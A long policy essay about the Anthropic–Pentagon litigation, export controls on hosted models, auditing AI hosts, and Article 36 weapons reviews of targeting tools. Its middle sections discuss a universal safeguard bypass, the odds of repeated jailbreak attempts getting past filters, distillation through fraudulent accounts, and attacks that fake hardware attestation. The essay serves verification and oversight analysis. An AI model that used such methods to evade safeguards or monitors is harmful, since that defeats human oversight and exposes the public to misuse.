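Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law Hegseth cited in the letter defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close".

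The Pentagon had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the appeals court in Washington can review actions under that law. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

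The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals judges didn't find that Anthropic had a hidden way to do so, but reasoned that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation. So a supplier's technical leverage lies mostly in the versions it has yet to deliver.

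The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

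Even if Anthropic won, it wouldn't get its contract back, because Lin also accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. By late August the Pentagon's general AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin (2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In October 정 (2026), summarising a BBC story for the Korean site iNews24, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because so many systems relied on the model, so Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the military for some months.

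### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the military was still using Claude. Claude was included in systems such as Maven, which sorts and analyses intelligence and is run by the software company Palantir. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced between six and ten older military data systems. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

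One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. US officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

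The court record makes that ignorance believable. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything. Lin called the limits on military use "purely contractual". If an official had broken those limits on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon.

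The contract's limits might not have covered the Minab strike even if Anthropic had known everything about it. They banned lethal autonomous warfare, which Amodei described in his February statement as removing humans entirely from selecting and attacking targets. If Claude had helped to put the school on a target list and an officer had approved the strike, the use would apparently have complied with the contract. A limit that covered such cases would have to specify how much checking the officer must do, and someone with access to the records would have to confirm that the officer had done it.

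Asking how a model was used can also hurt a supplier. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised the use of Claude with Palantir. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless listed the questioning among the reasons to exclude Anthropic, and the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's case. This gives other suppliers a reason not to ask how their models are used.

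### Whom each instrument can deter

| Instrument | Users or companies it can deter | Where it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export law | Sellers and cloud companies with American business to lose | Smugglers, armies, users of published weights |
| Open-model licence | Contractors that a court can reach | Foreign armies, anyone who keeps the work secret |
| Supply contract | Customers that need this supplier and whose use it can see | Armies with other suppliers or classified networks |

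Export law is stronger than licences or contracts against private companies because the state enforces it and can impose large penalties. It deters armies only indirectly, by making suppliers reluctant to deal with them. A licence on published weights can keep a law-abiding contractor from using a particular model, but the contractor can usually switch to a model released under the MIT licence.

Contracts have the most detailed terms of the three, and could in principle restrict a supplier's own government, which US export law doesn't try to do. But they work only while the customer can't easily replace the supplier. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also insisted on Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have found them much harder to refuse, though it might still have tried to compel a company to supply a model. If Congress wrote the limits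 into law, they would no longer depend on suppliers. "All lawful uses" would then exclude both uses whoever supplied the model, and inspectors with security clearances could examine the logs that Anthropic never saw.

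## Is hosted access a verifiable middle path?

Anthropic had a contract for the Pentagon's classified networks but no logs from them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the logs and also decides who gets an account and which requests the model answers. In *Structured Access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should use this control deliberately. Instead of publishing a powerful model or withholding it, they would let people use it at arm's length, with limits on what they could do with it. Developers would also have to stop users from copying or altering the model, since otherwise users could remove the limits. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do this because the user never holds the weights.

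### What a host can do

A host can offer the same model to different users with different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software. Such tiers would be pointless if the weights were published, because anyone could remove the safeguards. A legal ban on hacking would apply to users of both versions, but it wouldn't block their requests as a host's safeguards can.

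Fable 5's main safeguards are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. It made this safety margin much wider than in any earlier release, and many users complained.

Filters work better alongside logs. Suppose a filter blocks a certain trick 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But a run of blocked requests is easy to spot in the logs, and if the host closes the account after ten of them, the chance falls to about 10%. Limiting how many requests an account can send gives the host more time to notice.

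To investigate such attempts, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says has real drawbacks with customers. It can also withdraw the model, and had to do so three days after its release.

### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

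The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in the Fortune article *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, published at 12:25 the next morning.

Checking individual subscribers' passports wouldn't have solved the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that many requests come from a company's internal tools, software agents, or products that automatically switch to the newest model, rather than from a person who has logged in. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees and contractors, and in some cases of its customers'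 customers.

The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which are the only barrier between ordinary users and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users would do the same. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

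Anthropic's own statements partly supported the government's case. The company had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous for broad release. It also said that probably no developer could make a model immune to such bypasses, and that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Kahn reported that some observers said, in effect, that Anthropic should have expected the government to regulate its product as a weapon because the company had advertised it as one.

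In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every company. The US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

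These comparisons come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government hasn't published its own. But Anthropic named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the report, so either could have shown the results were wrong. If the results were right, a foreign army could get elsewhere anything the order denied it. The government could still reasonably worry that one bypass found within three days meant there were others.

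Nationality was a strange basis for the restriction, though. The bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and the order kept the models from British defenders as well as Chinese attackers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration who now often criticises it, pointed out on X that the same government favoured selling advanced chips to China. Ball couldn't tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, or just held extreme views on security.

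### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Bove puts the number of approved American companies and federal agencies at over 100. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

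By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic also made voluntary promises to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to set aside computing power for government tests. It began drafting a scale of bypass severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon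 finding would score very low on the first criterion. If both sides had accepted such a scale in advance, they could have judged the finding by the same criteria on 12 June.

The settlement replaced a nationality restriction with a better filter for the public model and a list of approved organisations for the more dangerous one. The US government now helps decide who belongs to trusted-user tiers, which began as a way for companies to manage risk. Anthropic chose the Mythos 5 partners itself before the order, but afterwards the government approved them, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for some foreign partners. Another developer released its new models on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

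### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Anthropic's Fable 5 a question, they receive text, and the weights stay on a server. Before June 2026, BIS had answered several times whether this kind of access counts as an export, and each time its answer favoured the host.

BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity over the internet wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider didn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. So the provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. It still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain foreign missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This advice stood for 17 years, and it probably helps explain why a large AI company had no system for checking nationality.

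In a 2011 opinion, BIS considered foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's servers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reports that BIS didn't require licences for these staff under its rule on showing controlled technology to foreigners. DeButts (2014) adds that the opinion covers only the customers' content on the servers. The usual rules apply if foreign employees get access to other controlled technology.

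The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to hosted AI. It covers online stores that let people run a program on the seller's server without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner running Photoshop on an American server, who can do exactly what someone with a downloaded copy can do. The opinion concluded that this exports no software, because the user only sends in data and gets processed data back, but added that it might export technology.

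The government's best argument may be that a language model can give users working instructions they never had, whereas Photoshop returns their own picture. If an answer contained controlled technical information, sending it abroad could be an export even though the model never left the country. But this argument would justify controlling only those answers, and most of Fable 5's answers contain no such information.

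The government could also argue that the facts have changed. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it couldn't see what its customers were running. An AI host's classifiers scan every request, so it may be easier to show that the host knew about a prohibited use. BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts could lead to different obligations.

The June letter didn't rely on either argument, as far as Mayer Brown's analysis shows. It cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual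 basis for using the military-intelligence rule. But the rule is tied to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. The letter also didn't name any item for which the models were necessary, though the legal definition of "technology" seems to require one.

The order was better justified for Anthropic's foreign employees than for its customers, at least for employees who handle the weights or the code, because they may get access to much more than the model's answers.

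No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal case management software, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

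Congress may settle the question first with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which announced the Senate version, says current law doesn't explicitly address remote access. In June, however, the Commerce Department acted as though it did.

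The bill alone wouldn't require a licence for any hosted model. BIS removed closed weights from its control list in November 2026, so it would have to add a new entry or keep sending letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category for newly controlled items to publish the technical thresholds it is concerned about, which would at least give every developer the same warning.

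The three opinions are still partly valid. Mayer Brown found them on the agency's website at the end of June. The November rule on rented chips then restricted some remote access, and the law firm Wiley judges in its alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The rule does not settle whether access is an export, because it licenses the movement of chips. A Chinese officer who asks a model hosted in Virginia a few hundred questions a day would be far below the rule's threshold, and the chips never left the country.

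### Who can check what

A host's claims can be verifiable to the host itself, to its own government or to another government, and these are very different standards. The table gives rough judgements for some claims a host might make.

| Claim | Host | Its own government | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public service is off | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trying to use it |
| The public filter blocks a certain request | Yes | Yes, by testing | Yes, if it can get an account |
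| A certain army isn't a customer | Only if its identity checks work | With access to the host's records | No |
| Nobody is running a separate copy | Only on its own machines | Only if it knows where to look | No |

Even the host can't be sure who its users are. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An identity check that stopped 99% of those would have left 240. A low limit on requests per account would then have seriously slowed the distillation, which needs millions of answers. The same limit would hardly affect an army that wanted help planning one operation, because a single working account would be enough.

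An outsider can also use a real customer's identity. In April 2026, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, so a careful check of the contractor wouldn't have kept them out.

Resellers add another layer between the developer and the user. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 separately on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own customers, and those customers may build products and sell them to others. Each company in the chain might know who it is selling to, but none might know both who is asking a question and what the question is. The US government has begun to require companies further down the chain to screen users. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, some chips can be exported to China only if the final recipient screens remote users and keeps out prohibited ones. That recipient would be in China, where American inspectors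 could not check the screening unless the Chinese government let them in.

Hosts could share more of what they notice. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill two House members introduced on 26 June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reporting is useful when a host wants to help, but it gives hosts no reason to look for problems among their best customers.

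Better checking means keeping more data about people who have done nothing wrong. Legion's requests to Fable 5, for example, may well have contained confidential papers from its customers' legal cases. Keeping logs for thirty days gives Anthropic enough time to investigate a burst of attacks, but most of the ordinary logs would be gone if an inspector arrived three months after a suspicious military operation. Keeping them for years would help the inspector but also create a very attractive target for foreign spies.

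When a government runs a closed model on its own network, as with Claude at the Pentagon and o3 at Los Alamos, it is in effect the host. Under structured access, it then sets the rules for its own use and decides whether anyone else sees the logs.

Putting the model on a commercial server doesn't solve the problem if the host works for one of the governments under inspection. Google, OpenAI and xAI all supply models to the Pentagon. China would have little reason to believe any of them if they said the American army wasn't using a model for some forbidden purpose, and US secrecy law might prevent them from giving a truthful answer. American officials would be just as sceptical of DeepSeek. The June order showed that the US government could get a host to cut off every foreign customer within hours. That is impressive enforcement, but it made the trust problem worse, because a foreign government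 could conclude that the same host would also keep quiet if told to.

### How auditors could help

An outside auditor could examine a host's identity checks, filters and logs without handing them to a rival government. Much of this needs no new technology. Cloud companies already pay accounting firms to check their security controls, and CAISI and AISI already test models' safeguards. Public filters are the easiest to test because an auditor can pose as a customer and see which requests the host refuses. To test a tier with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, the auditor would need access to that tier too.

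The auditor also needs to know that the model and filter it tested are the ones customers get. *Attestation* is a technical way to show this. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with the key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public record and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Changing even one line of the software changes the fingerprint. In principle, a host could use attestation to prove that a server was running a certain model behind a certain filter, without revealing the weights or anybody's questions.

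Commercial products already use attestation. Nvidia has built it into its data-centre chips since the H100, and Apple has used it since 2024 to assure iPhone owners that its AI servers run only software that outside researchers can inspect. Both systems are designed mainly to protect customers from hackers or dishonest employees of the host.

A dishonest state is much harder to guard against, because it controls the building that houses the servers. In October 2025 a team of academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running. The team could then fake some of the proof for Nvidia's chips as well. Tamper-resistant cases and surprise visits would make such an attack riskier, but no government has yet shown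 that they would be enough to stop another government. China would also have to trust that Nvidia hadn't kept a copy of its chips' keys for the American intelligence services, and the United States would need the same assurance about Huawei and China's.

A host could also edit its logs before the auditor arrives. To allay this suspicion, it could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log that evening, so that the auditor could detect any later change. Web browsers have relied for years on similar public logs to catch false security certificates, so the method is mature.

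Reading the logs is harder. If a fraction *f* of requests breaks the rules and the auditor reads *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Reading a random sample of requests is a good way to check that the filters are running, but a poor way to find a rare customer who makes forbidden requests. If 100 out of 100 million requests are for forbidden military uses, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has a 1% chance of finding any, and would have to read about 3 million for a 95% chance.

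Alternatively, software could search the whole log inside an attested machine and report only a count of suspicious requests. This would protect privacy much better than handing over the text, but the software would often lack the context to tell a military request from a civilian one. It could more reliably match accounts against a list of known military organisations, as long as those organisations used their own names.

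*Zero-knowledge proofs* are a more ambitious option. They let a host prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing the model or requiring the auditor to trust the chip. But they have been very slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Even a much faster version would probably be practical only for spot checks on a model many times that size.

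All these methods examine only the machines and logs that the host declares. To look for undeclared use, an auditor could compare the work needed to produce the logged answers with the work the chips could have done. The estimate would have to be very precise. If a data centre had 10,000 chips and the auditor could account for 95% of their work, the remaining capacity would equal 500 chips, enough to run 125 copies of a model the size of GLM-5.3.

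## What do weapons reviews under Article 36 catch and miss?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires a state party to review any new weapon, *means of warfare* (roughly, equipment) or *method of warfare* (a way of using it) that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review starts from the system an army wants to use, so it applies whether the army trained the model, bought it, downloaded it or stole it. Auditing hosts, licensing exports and counting training operations, by contrast, all depend on keeping track of the model.

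Each state reviews its own weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recounts that some governments wanted the Protocol to create an international body to assess new weapons, but too few others supported the idea.

### What a review asks

The standard manual is the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006). It tells reviewers to check first whether a treaty or customary law bans the weapon outright, as with poison, chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind people. If no such ban exists, they apply the general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, or that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can aim them at a specific military target.

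If no rule applies, Lawand thinks reviewers should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, doubts that these form a separate test, because states haven't treated them as one in practice.

Many weapons are lawful in some circumstances and not others. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer could approve the vehicle with conditions, which the army would write into its operating procedures. Reviewers only have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use, since someone could misuse almost any weapon.

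Lawand adds two points that matter for AI. Reviewers should have the power to order tests, and a state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval.

### Who conducts reviews

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China and Russia but not the United States, Israel, India or Pakistan. The best available count of states known to review new weapons is "fewer than 20", which Buchan takes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist. That count includes the United States and Israel, so at most about a tenth of the parties are known to conduct the reviews the treaty requires.

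The figure is old, and some states may review weapons without saying so, but other evidence also suggests that few states conduct reviews. SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, collected the procedures of nine states. At a 2015 forum described in the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), fourteen states compared how they review weapons.

The United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, but treats them as its own policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel also reviews weapons without accepting a legal duty to do so. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that both have a duty anyway, because the Geneva Conventions themselves require states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war, and a state that fields a system without checking whether it can be used lawfully hasn't taken a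 reasonable step to prevent violations. The argument is persuasive, but neither government has conceded it.

The Pentagon also reviews autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The deputy secretary can waive this approval in an emergency, but not the legal review. A weapon that suggests or ranks targets but attacks only those an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and usually doesn't need the senior approval. Because the directive is a policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

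### Reviewing a tool that ranks targets

Suppose an army downloads an open-weight model, and a contractor fine-tunes it on intelligence reports and aerial images. Each morning the model gives a commander a ranked list of buildings the enemy may be using. The commander decides which to attack.

The reviewer must first decide whether Article 36 covers the tool. It isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, because it produces a list, and a list can't injure anyone. It could be part of a *weapon system* if it were integral to one. Buchan's example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, which goes from spotting a rocket to shooting it down in one unbroken process. With this tool, a human decision comes between the list and any attack.

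Buchan would still classify the tool as a means of warfare, a term that covers equipment with a direct impact on an army's ability to attack. On this view, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggested people and buildings in Gaza as targets, needed reviews even though officers made the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not need one.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) finds it unclear how far Article 36 covers decision support systems. It reports the ICRC's view that a tool built into a weapons platform is a means of warfare, while a tool that influences how an army uses its weapons is a method. The United States, however, reviews only "weapons or weapon systems". The same decision support tool could therefore get a full legal review in one army and none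 in an allied one.

If the review goes ahead, reviewers can easily answer the early questions, because no treaty bans software that ranks targets and the software itself causes no suffering. They will find it harder to judge whether a commander who relies on the software's ranking can still distinguish military buildings from civilian ones.

A single accuracy figure won't answer it. Suppose the city has 10,000 buildings and the enemy uses 100 of them. The tool lists 90 of those 100 and wrongly lists 2% of the others, which is 198 buildings. The contractor could truthfully call it 98% accurate, although 69% of the buildings on its list are civilian. If *b* is the share of buildings that are military, *d* the share of those that the tool lists, and *f* the share of civilian buildings it lists by mistake, then

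*share of the list that is wrong* = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*)

In a district where the enemy uses 20% of the buildings, the same tool with the same error rates would produce a list with only 8% of its entries wrong. So the reviewer needs test results for the places where the army expects to use the tool, and for the part of the list that the commander will read.

The reviewer also needs many test cases. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. Testing ten combinations of terrain, season and type of building to that standard would take 3,000 buildings whose real use the army already knows. Few armies will have such records for a country they haven't fought in.

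The commander and staff are part of the system too. Blanchard and Bruun warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which can lead officers to approve it passively. A reviewer could test for this by giving officers lists with known mistakes to check at wartime speed. If they rejected 90% of the 198 civilian buildings, about 20 would remain on the list, but if they rejected only half, 99 would remain, more than the 90 real military targets.

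Buchan argues that a system's good record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can give a sound technical explanation for it. Enemies can also tamper with the data or change how things look, for example by making a school bus resemble a military transport. Buchan wants technical experts to convince the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, with strict conditions or a refusal if they can't. Applied literally, this standard would probably rule out most large models, because their developers can't fully explain them.

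Companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability and classification among the reasons a state may not get it. Lawand says buyers should obtain all the relevant data from the vendor before they buy. An army that downloads an open model may have no vendor to ask, but it can test the weights as much as it likes.

A sensible reviewer might approve the tool for targeting buildings but not individual people, limit it to named regions, and require an officer to confirm each target from a separate, recent source. US officials have blamed outdated intelligence for the strike on the school in Minab, and requiring a recent source addresses that kind of mistake. But the requirement only works if officers follow it under pressure, and the reviewer is usually not there to check.

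### When does an update need a new review?

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, but software changes all the time, so reviewers have to decide when an updated weapon counts as new. Lawand's guide counts an existing weapon as new if a modification alters its function, and also calls for another review when new evidence about its performance emerges. Buchan's test is whether the change is material, as it would be if a program that guards an army's own network were allowed to attack the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be material. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives, which Buchan thinks goes further than the treaty requires.

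Applied to the ranking tool, these tests suggest the following.

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A different base model | Yes | The old test results describe another system |
| More fine-tuning | Repeat the tests, and review again if the results change | A small run can change which buildings the tool lists |
| A new source of data, such as phone records | Usually | The tool may make new kinds of mistakes and raise privacy questions |
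| A link to a weapon | Yes | The tool may become part of a weapon system |
| Use in another region | Yes, unless the first review covered it | The share of wrong entries may change |
| A clearer screen layout | Usually not | Unless it makes officers check less carefully |

Even a $60 fine-tuning run could require a new review if it changed what the tool does, because the amount of computing doesn't matter here. Connecting the tool to a weapon may be the smallest technical change, but it matters most legally. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes in which a decision-support tool is connected to fire control and can cue a weapon automatically.

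This is a better trigger than a compute threshold, but it requires much more work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a newer version by early December. An army that always wanted the best open model would have to repeat most of its review every few months. Governments also want to adopt AI faster. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* mentions a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth set out a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. To keep up, an army could set the tests and passing scores in the first review, run the tests automatically on every update, and send the system back to the lawyers if it fails any of them.

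### How much a review can control

A review has an advantage over upstream control because it doesn't depend on keeping the model scarce. It can also impose much more specific limits than a supplier's contract can, and the army can't escape those limits by changing suppliers.

In an Article 36 review, the government chooses the questions, runs the tests and judges the results. Most of the review bodies that Lawand describes are part of the defence ministry, which also wants the weapon. Sweden instead used a delegation appointed by the government as a whole. States usually keep their reviews secret, often for understandable reasons, since a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would be very useful to an enemy. The Protocol lets other parties ask about a state's procedures, but each state decides who may see the results. Outsiders can't inspect the evidence or tell how often a review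 has stopped a weapon.

An Article 36 review is useful mainly to a government that wants to obey the law. It can stop such a government from fielding a tool that is far less reliable than the contractor claimed. A government that intends to attack civilians can skip the review, or base it on a lawful use that it doesn't intend to keep to.

Reviews also apply existing law rather than create new law. Goussac and Liivoja call them essential but insufficient, and point out that reviews can't settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI should be off-limits. Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, argues that it would be wrong to leave these decisions to national reviewers.

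### Proposals for better reviews

Most proposals ask states to be more open about how they conduct reviews, not about what they find. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states share when they review a system and what standards they use. France has proposed exchanging information on procedures and agreeing on best practices. Some states already hold such exchanges. A post by barnoldlaw (2024) describes an April 2024 meeting in Sydney where experts from eight countries, including Britain and the United States, discussed reviews of autonomous weapons. These exchanges probably help lawyers set up a review process, but reading a state's procedures gives a rival government very little evidence of whether the state follows them.

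A more useful change would be to review software based on what it does, whether or not it counts as a weapon. The Lieber Institute's article supports this *functional approach*, in which the state asks whether international law regulates anything the system does and, if so, reviews whether the system can comply. The ranking tool would clearly qualify for review, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. An American reviewer could use this approach without any change to the treaty.

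Another idea is to make military AI "lawful by design" by considering the law from the start of development. The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) says that what this means in practice remains an open question. One option is to program legal rules into the system. That could work for a simple rule, such as never listing a registered hospital as a target without a lawyer's approval. It would work badly for judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because that depends on the military value of the particular attack.

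### What states decided in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text.

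The states left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Because the convention works by consensus, a few reluctant states could weaken the text.

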